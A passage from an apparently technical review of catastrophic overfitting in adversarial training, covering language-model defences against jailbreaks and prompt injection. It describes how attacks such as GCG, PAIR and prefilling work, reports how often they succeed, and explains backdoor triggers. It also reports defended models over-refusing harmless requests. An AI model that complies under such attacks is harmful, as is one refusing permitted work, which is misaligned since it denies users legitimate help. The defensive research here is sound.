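| Several steps | 74.2% | 37.1% |
| Several steps, normalised | 64.5% | 59.1% |

The trained network resists the kind of attack it was trained on far better than the normalised multi-step attack, against which training barely helps. It still classifies about 41% of the shapes correctly under the multi-step attack, so the defence is weak but has not collapsed.

There is little direct evidence of catastrophic overfitting in speech models. In *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Villalba and colleagues (2021) use FGSM and PGD training as baselines for speaker identification systems. They warn that adversarial training protects poorly against attacks not used in training, and point out that an earlier study of PGD training tested robustness at only one radius, 0.002. Poor protection against unfamiliar attacks is not evidence of catastrophic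 overfitting, because showing that would require tracking accuracy under a strong attack during training.

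## Language models trained against perturbed embeddings

Adversarial training of language models often relies on short gradient attacks, much like the image training in which catastrophic overfitting first appeared, but the attacks alter the vectors that represent words instead of pixel values. No published experiment has shown a sudden collapse in a language model, and no paper appears to report catastrophic overfitting in one by name. Two other failures have been reported: robustness that does not carry over to some text attacks, and refusal of harmless requests. But very few experiments could have detected a collapse, so the lack of reports is only weak evidence that language models are immune.

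### From searching text to perturbing embeddings

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Its first layer replaces each token with an embedding, typically a list of a few thousand numbers, and the later layers work only with those numbers. An attacker who wants an answer the model would normally refuse to give can reword the request or append a string of tokens that makes the model comply.

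Finding such a string is a discrete search, since there are no small steps between one token and the next. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different strings of 20 tokens. Greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a widely used attack, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps, runs the model on hundreds of candidates and keeps the best one. R2D2, an early adversarial training method for language models, takes five GCG steps per attack and tries 512 candidates at each, which requires 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model for a single training example.

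In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) replaced this search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings, for a total of 20 passes. One weight update took 3.2 seconds instead of 1,568, and a full training run needed at least 299 times fewer passes than R2D2.

### The CAT algorithm

Their main method is CAT, short for continuous adversarial training. Each adversarial training example consists of a harmful request x, a harmful answer ŷ and a safe answer y, which is always the same short refusal. The attack adds a perturbation to the embedding of every token in the request, and each step makes the harmful answer more likely:

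$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta \log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta^t)\big)\Big)$$

Here f is the probability that the model assigns to an answer, and Π projects each token's perturbation onto an L2 ball of radius ε. This attack pushes the model towards a particular harmful answer, whereas the usual image attack pushes a model towards any wrong answer.

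Xhonneux and colleagues set ε relative to the average length of the model's embeddings, using 0.05 for Mistral-7B and Llama2-7B and 0.075 for Zephyr-7B. For Gemma (2 billion parameters) and Phi-3-Mini (3.8 billion), the paper's text gives 0.1, but its list of CAT settings gives 0.3.

The step size matters because long steps relative to the radius were a main cause of catastrophic overfitting in image training. For Mistral-7B, α was 0.0001 and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so one sign step has an L2 length of 0.0001 × √4096, or 0.0064. If α is an absolute size, a single step reaches the boundary when the average embedding is shorter than about 0.13, while all ten are needed when its length is 1.28. The ten-step attack could therefore be anything from a careful search to nearly a one-step attack, depending on the embeddings' length.

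The model then minimises three terms:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\log f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f_\theta(y_u \mid x_u)$$

The first term makes the refusal more likely under attack, and the second makes the harmful answer less likely. The third trains the model on ordinary conversations, written here as x_u and y_u, to keep it useful. Training uses seven ordinary examples for every harmful one. Without them, the model could easily reduce the first two terms by refusing everything. The second term tended to dominate training, so Xhonneux and colleagues set cut-offs beyond which further progress on either of the first two terms barely lowers the loss.

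A variant, CAPO, needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model under attack with the original model f₀ on the unaltered request:

$$h = \log\frac{f_\theta(y \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(y \mid x)} - \log\frac{f_\theta(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)}{f_0(\hat{y} \mid x)}, \qquad \text{loss} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β = 0.25, the target for h is 2, so the odds of the refusal against the harmful answer should be e², or about 7.4, times those in the original model. Exceeding the target raises the loss again, which discourages the model from refusing everything.

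### What would count as a collapse

A collapsed language model would refuse harmful requests under the short embedding attack used in training but comply under a longer attack of the same radius. The loss of robustness would also have to be sudden.

Text attacks are a less direct test because they lie outside the training threat model. Two embeddings of length r with cosine similarity c are r√(2 − 2c) apart. For unrelated tokens, with c near 0, this is about 1.4r, which is 5 to 28 times CAT's training radius. Another token would fall inside a ball of radius 0.1r only if c were at least 0.995. A model that withstands every perturbation in the ball could therefore still fail after a single token swap, and the ball doesn't cover attacks that append tokens.

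Four kinds of finished model are easy to confuse.

| Model | Short training attack | Longer embedding attack, same radius | Text attacks | Harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed | Refuses | Complies | Probably complies | Answers |
| Robust only near the original embeddings | Refuses | Refuses | Complies | Answers |
| Over-refusing | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Never robust | Complies | Complies | Complies | Answers |

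Most published tests cover only the last two columns, which cannot separate the first two kinds of model.

### CAT against text attacks

Xhonneux and colleagues trained five models with ten attack steps, adjusting small added matrices instead of all the weights. They tested each model on 40 harmful requests, so each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points. Besides GCG, they used AutoDAN, which evolves jailbreak text with a genetic algorithm, and PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded and the percentage of 40 harmless requests that each model answered.

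| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | Harmless answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 100 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 97.5 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 65 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 100 |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 100 |
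| Zephyr-7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Zephyr-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 99 |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 42.5 |
| Llama2-7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 97.5 |
| Llama2-7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 95 |

Training on perturbed embeddings gave substantial protection against attacks on real text. The clearest exception is Mistral-7B, where CAT reduced GCG's success rate by 70 points but PAIR's by only 12.5. This looks like poor transfer rather than collapse, because the model withstood GCG on most requests even though GCG is a much longer search than the training attack.

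Some of the apparent robustness comes from over-refusal. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of a set of harmless requests worded like the harmful training requests. It refused plain commands but accepted politer versions of them, whether or not the content was harmful. Xhonneux and colleagues describe this as overfitting to the safety objective, which differs from overfitting to an attack. Testing on a small set of harmless requests can also fail to reveal over-refusal. The CAT-trained Zephyr model answered nearly all of the harmless requests but refused 217 of 5,700 exam questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, when they were in its normal chat format. R2D2 refused 308.

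### Attacks on the trained models' embeddings

The closest thing to a direct test for collapse is in the same paper's appendix, where Xhonneux and colleagues attacked the embeddings of their finished models. Within the training radius, the trained models resisted the attack better than the originals. When the researchers removed the limit on the radius, the attack made the harmful answer almost certain for every model, so they concluded that misleading gradients were not hindering it.

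The unlimited attack is useful for detecting models whose gradients have become useless everywhere. It is weaker evidence about collapse, because it can leave the small region around the original embeddings where training might have hidden the errors. It would also easily break a collapsed image network, since ordinary PGD already does, so its success doesn't rule out collapse. The limited attack is better evidence, provided it ran for clearly more than the ten steps used in training. Neither attack shows how robustness changed during training.

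A comparison across Gemma models supports the same conclusion. The loss left after an embedding attack correlated at 0.99 with the loss left after GCG. A collapsed model would break this pattern, since it would resist the training attack but not GCG. However, the reported p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation this strong gives with only four models. Their consistency is mildly reassuring about the settings used, but it doesn't rule out collapse under other settings.

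### One step instead of ten

Xhonneux and colleagues also trained Gemma with a single attack step equal in length to the perturbation radius, leaving the other CAPO settings unchanged. This is the nearest equivalent of FGSM training. One-step training reduced GCG's success rate by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten steps. The original rate was 70%, so about 3 of 40 attacks still succeeded after one-step training and about 7 after ten-step training. With so few requests, the difference is too small to show that one step is better.

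The one-step model's benchmark scores fell slightly more. It lost 2.5 points instead of 1.4 on MMLU, and 4.6 instead of 2.6 on the easier part of the ARC science test. CAPO training without any attack changed GCG's success rate by only 2.5 points, so the robustness came from the embedding attack and not from fine-tuning alone.

These results are hard to reconcile with a complete collapse. A collapsed model would probably have stayed close to the original 70%. GCG checks the true loss before accepting a swap, so misleading gradients alone are less likely to make it fail. But GCG was the only attack in this experiment. Xhonneux and colleagues cite Wong and colleagues' paper on fast image training as a source of possible improvements, but do not report a longer embedding attack on the one-step model.

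The geometry of the step may also have helped. If the attack projects the step back onto the L2 ball, each of the 2,048 numbers in a Gemma embedding changes by ε/√2048, about 2% of ε, whereas FGSM changes each number by the full ε.

Training may also have been too short for a collapse. The main CAPO runs lasted 360 weight updates with 64 examples each, or about 23,000 attacked examples. Collapse in image training often appears only in longer runs, and nobody seems to have extended one-step language-model training to look for it.

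### Changing the radius

The evidence about larger radii is confusing. Xhonneux and colleagues trained seven Gemma models with CAPO, using radii from 0.00125 to 0.3 and several values of β. They measured robustness by GCG's final loss, which is high when the attack fails to make the harmful answer likely. According to the paper's main text, larger radii made the models more robust but less useful.

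The appendix describes the opposite. As the radius grew from 0.0125 to 0.1, GCG's loss reportedly fell from about 14.9 to nearly 0, while the MMLU score rose from 0 to about 0.39. If this were right, it would look more like catastrophic overfitting, because the model would lose robustness at larger radii but keep its ordinary ability.

The main text is probably closer to the truth. Training with no attack left MMLU almost unchanged, so a tiny radius should not have reduced it to zero. Reversing the appendix's figures doesn't resolve the discrepancy either, because the main CAPO run at a radius of 0.1 kept an MMLU score of 37.5%. The most robust and least useful model may instead have been trained at a radius of 0.3. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, this sweep cannot support a claim about whether or where robustness fails.

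In *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, Fu and Wang (2026) studied a simplified transformer that learns from examples in its prompt. Each prompt contains input-output pairs related by a linear rule, followed by a new input whose output the model must predict. Training perturbs the embeddings of the example inputs, while the test attack alters some of the inputs themselves. Fu and Wang proved an upper limit on the model's error under the test attack that falls as the training radius grows. This gives one reason why perturbing embeddings can protect against changes to the original input.

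The limit also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches changes in different directions. Very large and very small values both weaken the guarantee. Intuitively, strong stretching can move a small input change outside the training ball, while strong shrinking leaves so little of the input's information that a small perturbation can obscure it. Fu and Wang therefore added a penalty on the variance of the singular values to CAT. This improved the balance between robustness and usefulness in tests with six language models and six jailbreak attacks.

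The theory cannot rule out catastrophic overfitting because it assumes training on the worst perturbation in the ball, which an attack with few steps may miss. A larger training radius can improve the theoretical guarantee while making a one-step attack less reliable.

### Earlier work on text classifiers

Researchers perturbed embeddings in text classifiers well before they applied the method to chatbots. *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks* (Yang, Liu and He, 2024) describes FreeLB and similar methods as ways to improve accuracy on ordinary text, not robustness, so they provide little evidence about collapse. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) reports that others have blamed the approach's limited success on perturbations that don't resemble real text attacks. For this reason, some later methods restrict the perturbed embedding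 to mixtures of a word's synonyms.

Yang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model commonly used for classification, with a single normalised gradient step:

$$\delta = \delta^0 + \varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}$$

The starting point δ⁰ has random magnitudes but keeps the signs of the previous epoch's perturbation. The method, FAT, ran for 30 epochs, which takes about as much computation as ten epochs with a five-step attack. The table gives accuracy under TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with synonyms.

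| Training | IMDB film reviews | AG News topics | QNLI question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 24.5% | 20.5% | 5.3% |
| Five-step attack | 26.3% | 37.2% | 28.1% |
| FAT with a random start | 67.3% | 60.8% | 44.8% |
| FAT | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |

The five-step figures come from an earlier paper, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of step count. FAT also kept 46.8% accuracy on IMDB under GBDA, a gradient-based text attack that reduced the ordinary classifier to 0.4%. One-step training did not destroy robustness to these attacks.

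Yang and colleagues chose a single step because extra steps hardly changed the direction of the perturbation. On IMDB, one-step and multi-step perturbations had the same sign in over 90% of their coordinates, where chance would give about 50%. In an image network undergoing catastrophic overfitting, the directions of FGSM and PGD diverge sharply. But Yang and colleagues measured this agreement only on ordinary classifiers and on classifiers trained with several steps. They should also have measured it on the classifiers trained with one step, since those are the ones that might have learned to mislead a one-step attack.

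During FAT training, perturbations from successive epochs agreed in sign on 77% to 97% of their coordinates. A sudden collapse would probably have disrupted this agreement, but comparing two one-step attacks cannot show whether a longer attack would find different perturbations.

FAT also withstood changes that cause trouble in image training. Yang and colleagues varied the step size, which also approximately sets the size of the perturbation, from 0.1 to 1.0. Robust accuracy peaked at 0.2 and declined considerably at larger values, but even the worst result was well above the other defences' results. Ordinary accuracy also fell, particularly on QNLI. This looks like the effect of training on excessively strong perturbations rather than a collapse.

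Their longest runs lasted 40 epochs. Robustness on IMDB fell slightly after epoch 30, which they attribute to overfitting as the perturbations became too similar. Robustness on the other two datasets kept rising slowly. Thirty epochs on IMDB amount to 750,000 attacked examples, far more than in the CAPO runs, so these classifiers had more training in which to collapse.

Reusing old perturbations, which can destroy robustness in image training, did not cause a collapse either. When Yang and colleagues updated the perturbations only every third epoch, accuracy under TextFooler fell from 70.8% to 64.0% on IMDB and from 62.3% to 60.1% on AG News. But all of these classifier tests used text attacks, so a longer attack on the embeddings might still have exposed a weakness.

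### Attacks on hidden layers

Latent adversarial training perturbs the numbers that a model computes in its hidden layers. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) introduced an untargeted version for language models, which pushes the model away from the desired answer. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made the attack targeted, so it also pushes the model towards a specific harmful answer:

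$$L_{\text{attack}} = -\log P(\text{harmful answer}) - \log\big(1 - P(\text{refusal})\big)$$

PGD minimises this loss within an L2 limit. The attack usually perturbs four evenly spaced layers, each with its own limit, and only at the positions that hold the request. Training then reverses the roles of the two answers. In the jailbreak experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues combined this method with embedding-space training and compared the result with refusal training, which uses no adversarial perturbations. The table gives attack success rates for Llama3-8B.

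| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and hidden-layer attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot examples with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

Each figure for a trained model averages three random seeds, with standard errors of at most 2.1 points. If one of the three runs had collapsed, the spread should have been much larger, as it was in several image experiments. The training lowered the MMLU score from 63.8% to 61.3%.

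Embedding-space training alone was less consistent in one test on Llama2-7B. Under one of two automatic graders, prefilling attacks succeeded 14.6% of the time, with a standard error of 9.5 points, so at least one seed must have been considerably weaker than another. The variation seems specific to prefilling, because GCG's success rate under the same grader was 8.0%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. These results justify inspecting the individual runs, but they don't demonstrate a collapse.

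Sheshadri and colleagues do not vary the number of attack steps in their main comparisons. They chose the radius through a sweep and found that the radius, layers and data all had a strong influence. Training with untargeted attacks gave similar robustness in some tests but much worse results against prefilling and GCG, so the direction of the training attack matters as well as its strength. Training could also be numerically unstable, so it was important to avoid invalid values and mix in ordinary examples. A run that fails with invalid values is easy to notice, unlike catastrophic overfitting.

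*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a later implementation that perturbed the embeddings and three hidden layers over 500 training steps. It used 16 attack steps with a learning rate of 0.001 inside an L2 radius of 6.0. If these were sign steps from zero, they could move a 4,096-dimensional vector an L2 distance of at most 16 × 0.001 × 64, or about 1.02. The radius would then hardly restrict the change at any one token, and raising it would make no difference unless the steps were also longer. An experiment that changes only the nominal radius could therefore miss a collapse that a stronger attack would cause.

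### Retraining CAT and weighting hard examples

In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) retrained CAT with its public code and found that it gave less protection against GCG than the original paper reported. The table gives GCG's success rate on 40 requests.

| Model | Original | CAT, released model | CAT, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
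| Zephyr-7B | 77.5% | 15% | 22.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 87.5% | Not reported | 32.5% |
| Llama2-7B | 32.5% | 30% | 32.5% |
| Llama3-8B | 10% | 2.5% | 22.5% |

CAT gave Llama2-7B no clear benefit here, although Xhonneux and colleagues had measured a drop from 42.5% to 5%. On Llama3-8B, the retrained model was more vulnerable than the original, while the released model was less vulnerable. Different requests, different GCG settings or an unlucky training run could each explain part of these discrepancies. The retrained and released Llama3 models differ by eight requests out of 40, which is enough to justify running more seeds. An embedding attack would be needed to tell whether the retrained model had collapsed.

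After retraining with CAPO, Mistral-7B complied with 67.5% of harmful requests even when nobody had altered them. This failure differs from catastrophic overfitting, in which a model should still resist the attack it was trained on. Mistral-7B probably never learned the defence properly.

Zhang and colleagues' main contribution is WARDEN, which gives more weight to training examples with high loss. In its simplest form, an example with adversarial loss L is weighted in proportion to exp(L/τ). If two examples have losses of 1 and 3, they get 12% and 88% of the weight when τ = 1, and 45% and 55% when τ = 10. The best version recalculates the strength of the reweighting at every training step. It reduced the average success rate of four types of attack on the CAPO-trained Mistral model from 44.1% to 20.6%.

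Over-refusal again accounts for some of the improvement on other models. For Zephyr, the same version reduced average attack success from 22.6% to 12.1%, but the share of harmless requests answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%. With another version of WARDEN, CAT-trained Llama3-8B resisted every attack in the test but answered only 65% of harmless requests.

Zhang and colleagues left the embedding attack, its radius and its number of steps unchanged. They varied a separate "radius" that limits how unevenly training can weight the examples, not the size of the perturbation. WARDEN is unlikely to prevent catastrophic overfitting because it identifies hard examples by their loss under the training attack. A collapsed model has a low loss under that attack, even on examples where a stronger attack would succeed.

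### Five and ten steps against prompt injection

A prompt injection hides instructions in material that a model processes for its user, such as a web page or an email. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on embedding attacks could teach a model to ignore such instructions with little compute. Their main defence uses text attacks, but an appendix compares six kinds of embedding-space training on Llama-3.1-8B.

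Unlike CAT, the method perturbs ten new embeddings that it adds to the injected text. It places them at random between sentences or at the end of the injection, starts them at the embeddings of common words and optimises them for five or ten steps. The training loss, DPO, makes the model prefer an answer to the user over an answer to the injected instruction. For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained with fixed text injections and no embedding attack. Attack success is measured on SEP, a benchmark with 9,160 examples. The next two columns show results on MMLU-Pro, which tests science and other specialist knowledge, and GSM8K, which tests school mathematics.

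| Training attack | Steps | Successful injections | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 98.1% | 46.5% | 82.9% |
| Fixed text | – | 1.8% | 46.7% | 84.4% |
| Random places | 5 | 7.0% | 45.3% | 82.6% |
| Random places | 10 | 4.4% | 40.4% | 79.8% |
| Between sentences | 5 | 3.3% | 45.2% | 83.0% |
| Between sentences | 10 | 2.2% | 25.9% | 69.7% |
| End of injection | 5 | 4.4% | 46.7% | 83.5% |
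| End of injection | 10 | 2.2% | 38.9% | 80.4% |

None of the six configurations beat fixed text. Ten steps always gave more protection than five but reduced general ability, by almost 20 points on MMLU-Pro in the worst case. Catastrophic overfitting shows the opposite pattern.

The experiment changes the size of the attack along with the number of steps. Each step can move every number in an added embedding by roughly the learning rate of 0.0005, so ten steps can carry the embedding about twice as far as five. Keeping the total distance fixed while dividing it into more steps would show whether a more careful search helps. All six runs also used DPO, which Chen and colleagues found less effective than their own SecPO loss, so the results don't show how embedding attacks would perform with SecPO.

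The injections used to measure success were also fixed text, and low success rates on such tests can be misleading. Chen and colleagues report results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks for AI agents, for Qwen3.6-27B trained only on fixed injections. Fixed injections succeeded 2.2% of the time, but an attacker who could try up to 800 variants succeeded in 78.8% of cases. The undefended model's rates were 26.9% and 81.3%, so training barely reduced vulnerability to an attacker who could try many variants.

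This gap can be explained without a collapse, because the fixed injections never adapted to the model during training and there is no evidence that the model was ever robust to a search. Training on injections found by a text search, together with the SecPO loss, lowered the attack success rate from 78.8% to 8.8%. Chen and colleagues did not report the same search, or a longer embedding attack, for the six embedding-trained models, so those models could have a similar weakness despite their low attack success rates.

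## Explanations that might cover every case

Some explanations of catastrophic overfitting apply to only one kind of limit on the attacker. Gradient concentration matters when the attack ignores the size of each gradient entry, overfitting to sparse changes has been proposed for L1 training, and poorly chosen pixels have been proposed for L0 training. Five other explanations could in principle apply to any adversarial training. They concern the information in the perturbation, the features in the data, the movement of the weights and the variety of the attacks. Nearly all the experiments behind them used one-step L-infinity training of image classifiers, so most of their predictions for other settings are still untested.

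### Self-fitting

An FGSM perturbation depends on the label as well as the image and the weights, because the attack follows the gradient of the loss for that label. He and colleagues argue that the perturbation therefore contains information about the label, and that a collapsed network uses this information rather than the picture itself to classify attacked images. They call this self-fitting because the network learns to recognise a signal that its own gradients produced.

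To test the idea, they gave each image a random label r and ran FGSM with that label:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, r)\big)$$

This step should make class r less likely, so the network's predictions should match the random labels less than 10% of the time, the rate expected by chance with ten classes. Instead, the network that collapsed at ε = 16/255 assigned over 90% of the attacked images to their random labels. In another test, He and colleagues attacked one test image with each of the ten labels in turn. Short steps lowered the label's probability, but steps close to ε raised it, even for wrong labels, which boundary distortion alone doesn't predict.

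The result was much weaker at 8/255. Random-label accuracy peaked at about 40%, although the collapsed network classified 99.3% of ordinary FGSM examples correctly. The perturbation usually didn't outweigh the image content, so the network must have used both the perturbation and the image at this radius.

He and colleagues then looked for the part of the network that detects the signal. They measured how much each first-layer channel's output varied across attacked training images, and removed the channel that varied most.

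| Network | Change in clean accuracy | Change in FGSM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, before collapse | −0.4 points | −2.6 points |
| ResNet-18, after collapse | 0.4 points either way | −86.3 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, before collapse | −19.9 points | −19.5 points |
| WideResNet-28-10, after collapse | −10.4 points | −92.4 points |

Removing one of 64 channels cut the collapsed ResNet-18's FGSM accuracy to 13.0%. Clean accuracy changed by a negligible 0.4 points, which the paper's text reports as a rise and its table as a fall. The WideResNet has only 16 channels in its first layer, so removing one lowers accuracy even in the network that has not collapsed.

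Pruning did not restore robustness, as PGD accuracy stayed close to zero. The channel is therefore essential for recognising the perturbation but accounts for only part of the damage. With further training, the pruned network soon regained robustness, then lost it again some epochs later.

Self-fitting doesn't depend on taking a single step, so He and colleagues predicted that multi-step training could collapse too, and found that it did with long steps at 16/255. They report robust accuracy for those networks but no random-label results, so it's unclear whether self-fitting was the cause. The random-label test would also work under L2, L1 and L0 limits, though nobody seems to have tried it there. One-step L0 training looks like a promising place to try it, because the collapsed network scored higher under its training attack (90.4%) than on clean images (77.5%). In segmentation, an equivalent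 test would attack each image using another image's label map.

### The backdoor account

In a backdoor attack, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some of a model's training images. The trained model assigns any image containing the trigger to a chosen class but handles clean images normally. A related technique makes data "unlearnable" by giving every training image a pattern that reveals its correct class. A model trained on such data learns the patterns and fails on clean images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that collapse is a mild form of the same failure, with the FGSM perturbation as a weak trigger.

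Zhao and colleagues' first piece of evidence comes from CIFAR-10 at 16/255, where they compared the perturbations that FGSM produced for different classes. The distributions of perturbations differed clearly between classes in a stable network but overlapped completely in a collapsed one. They infer that a separate pathway through the network has come to dominate the gradient. But the overlap is awkward for their view, because class-specific triggers ought to make the classes easier to distinguish. They answer that the trigger makes up only a small part of the perturbation.

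A second experiment tries to remove the trigger. During training, they kept a running average of the perturbation directions for each class and added a penalty:

$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\alpha\,\big\|\delta_{\text{sign}} - \delta_{\text{class average}}\big\|_2$$

Minimising this term pushes each perturbation away from its class average, which should suppress any pattern the class shares. For FGSM with a random start at 16/255, final accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 0.00% to 14.76%. For FGSM-MEP, which starts each attack from perturbations accumulated over earlier epochs, it rose from 0.08% to 22.19%. The penalty also worked on CIFAR-100 and with a second network.

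These results fit the backdoor account, but they also fit other explanations. A penalty on gradient directions could make the loss smoother, as GradAlign does, which would prevent collapse whether or not triggers exist. The penalty's effect is also harder to interpret because the sign of a gradient doesn't respond to very small changes in the weights, so the penalty has to act through a smooth substitute. Extracting the trigger and adding it to clean images to induce a collapse would be more convincing, but Zhao and colleagues leave that to future work.

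They also tried standard methods for removing backdoors, training collapsed networks on clean images for one epoch. The table shows how many of three runs were stable afterwards.

| Repair | FGSM, random start | FGSM-MEP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Fine-tune all layers | 3 | 3 |
| Fine-tune only the first layers | 0 | 1 |
| Reset and freeze the first layers, fine-tune the rest | 3 | 1 |
| Reset the first layers, fine-tune all layers | 3 | 3 |

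Zhao and colleagues nevertheless call the recovery temporary because collapse tends to return, so the stable runs may have needed several repairs. Recovery after clean training is also weak evidence for a backdoor in particular, because a short period of PGD training restores collapsed networks too.

Their lasting remedy came from inspecting the weights. Collapsed networks had a few weights far from the average for their layer, so Zhao and colleagues penalised these outliers. Leaving out a tiny constant, the penalty for a weight w in a layer with mean absolute weight m is

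$$\exp\!\left(\frac{|w-m|}{m} - 10\right)|w-m|$$

The exponential factor is about 0.0001 for a weight twice the mean and about 8,100 for a weight 20 times the mean, so the penalty barely affects ordinary weights. It kept all three runs stable at 16/255, with final AutoAttack accuracy of 15.70% for FGSM with a random start and 22.21% for FGSM-MEP. An ordinary L2 penalty on the weights did not prevent collapse, and clipping large weights helped only partly.

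The best evidence for a link with backdoors is that the same penalty works on unlearnable data. The table gives clean accuracy after training on CIFAR-10 images that carry a fixed pattern for their class.

| Pattern size | Ordinary training | With outlier penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 17.50% | 86.71% | 86.95% |
| 6/255 | 10.05% | 86.48% | 86.89% |
| 8/255 | 9.85% | 46.57% | 86.32% |

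Zhao and colleagues explain the weaker result at 8/255 by saying that a network can associate a strong pattern with its class without developing unusual weights. That is plausible, but it means that outlier weights are not a general sign of trigger learning. Zhao and colleagues also don't measure trigger strength on a common scale for the two problems, which they would need to do to show that collapse is the weak-trigger version.

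The account suggests that language models could learn to treat the perturbation itself as a trigger for refusing. In CAT, the embedding-based training method, attacked requests always have the same refusal as their target, while ordinary conversations have no perturbation. One could test this by adding similar perturbations to harmless requests and counting refusals, but nobody seems to have done so. Such a trigger can't be the only thing these models learn, since they also resist text attacks.

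### Data features that induce collapse

Neither of these accounts does much to explain why training leads to such a shortcut. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues looked for the reason in the data. They induced collapse in L-infinity and L2 training by adding a class-specific pattern about as strong as the attack radius, and then examined why the strength has to match the radius.

In one experiment, researchers added a pattern of strength 8/255 to each training image, with a different pattern for each class. They trained networks without attacks, with PGD and with FGSM, using ε = 6/255 for the attacks. They then tested them on the original images, on images with the correct pattern and on images with another class's pattern. The network trained without attacks scored almost perfectly with correct patterns and near zero with wrong ones, so it used only the patterns. The PGD-trained network used both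 the pattern and the picture. The FGSM-trained network also used both until the collapse around epoch 8.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues infer that because a pattern of about this strength is excellent for ordinary classification but insufficient for robust classification, the network has to combine it with harder features of the picture, which makes the loss more curved. Curvature rose steeply before epoch 8 under both FGSM and PGD training, then levelled off under PGD but surged under FGSM, ending about 100 times higher. In their explanation, once the loss is so curved that FGSM fails, the training no longer forces the network to stay robust, and it returns to the easy pattern.

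A control experiment supports the middle of this chain. It removed from each picture every component that overlapped with the patterns, so the network no longer needed to combine the two. None of the previously tested pattern strengths and radii then caused a collapse, and curvature stayed low. This is the strongest causal evidence for any of the five accounts, because one change to the data produces the collapse and another prevents it while the training method stays the same.

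The evidence from unaltered images is less complete. Curvature also rises sharply when FGSM training collapses on ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Removing high-frequency detail (fine texture) from the images had mixed results.

| Images and radius | FGSM-trained, clean | FGSM-trained, robust | PGD-trained, clean | PGD-trained, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8/255 | 85.6% | 0.0% | 80.9% | 50.6% |
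| Without high frequencies, 8/255 | 81.1% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 49.7% |
| Original, 16/255 | 76.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 29.2% |
| Without high frequencies, 16/255 | 78.6% | 0.0% | 66.9% | 28.4% |

The filter prevents collapse at 8/255 but does not help at 16/255. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues suggest that features robust enough at the smaller radius are no longer robust at the larger one. They also induced collapse with random patterns, so the features that cause it need not have a particular frequency.

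Of the five accounts, only this one has had its mechanism tested directly under another norm, in the L2 experiment. Patterns also induced collapse on CIFAR-100, SVHN and two larger sets of photographs. On ImageNet-100, PGD found few adversarial examples after the collapse, and only AutoAttack revealed it. An L1 or L0 version would need a pattern matched to the attacker's budget, such as one covering about as many pixels as an L0 attacker may change. The attack is also essential in this account, because ten-step PGD training on the same patterned images did not collapse.

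### Weight drift

Pan studied where the weights go. While retraining a network with plain FGSM at 8/255, he saved the current weights w every 100 batches together with a running average of them, updated after each batch:

$$\bar{w} \leftarrow 0.9995\,\bar{w} + 0.0005\,w$$

In the 100 batches that contained the collapse, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights' accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46%.

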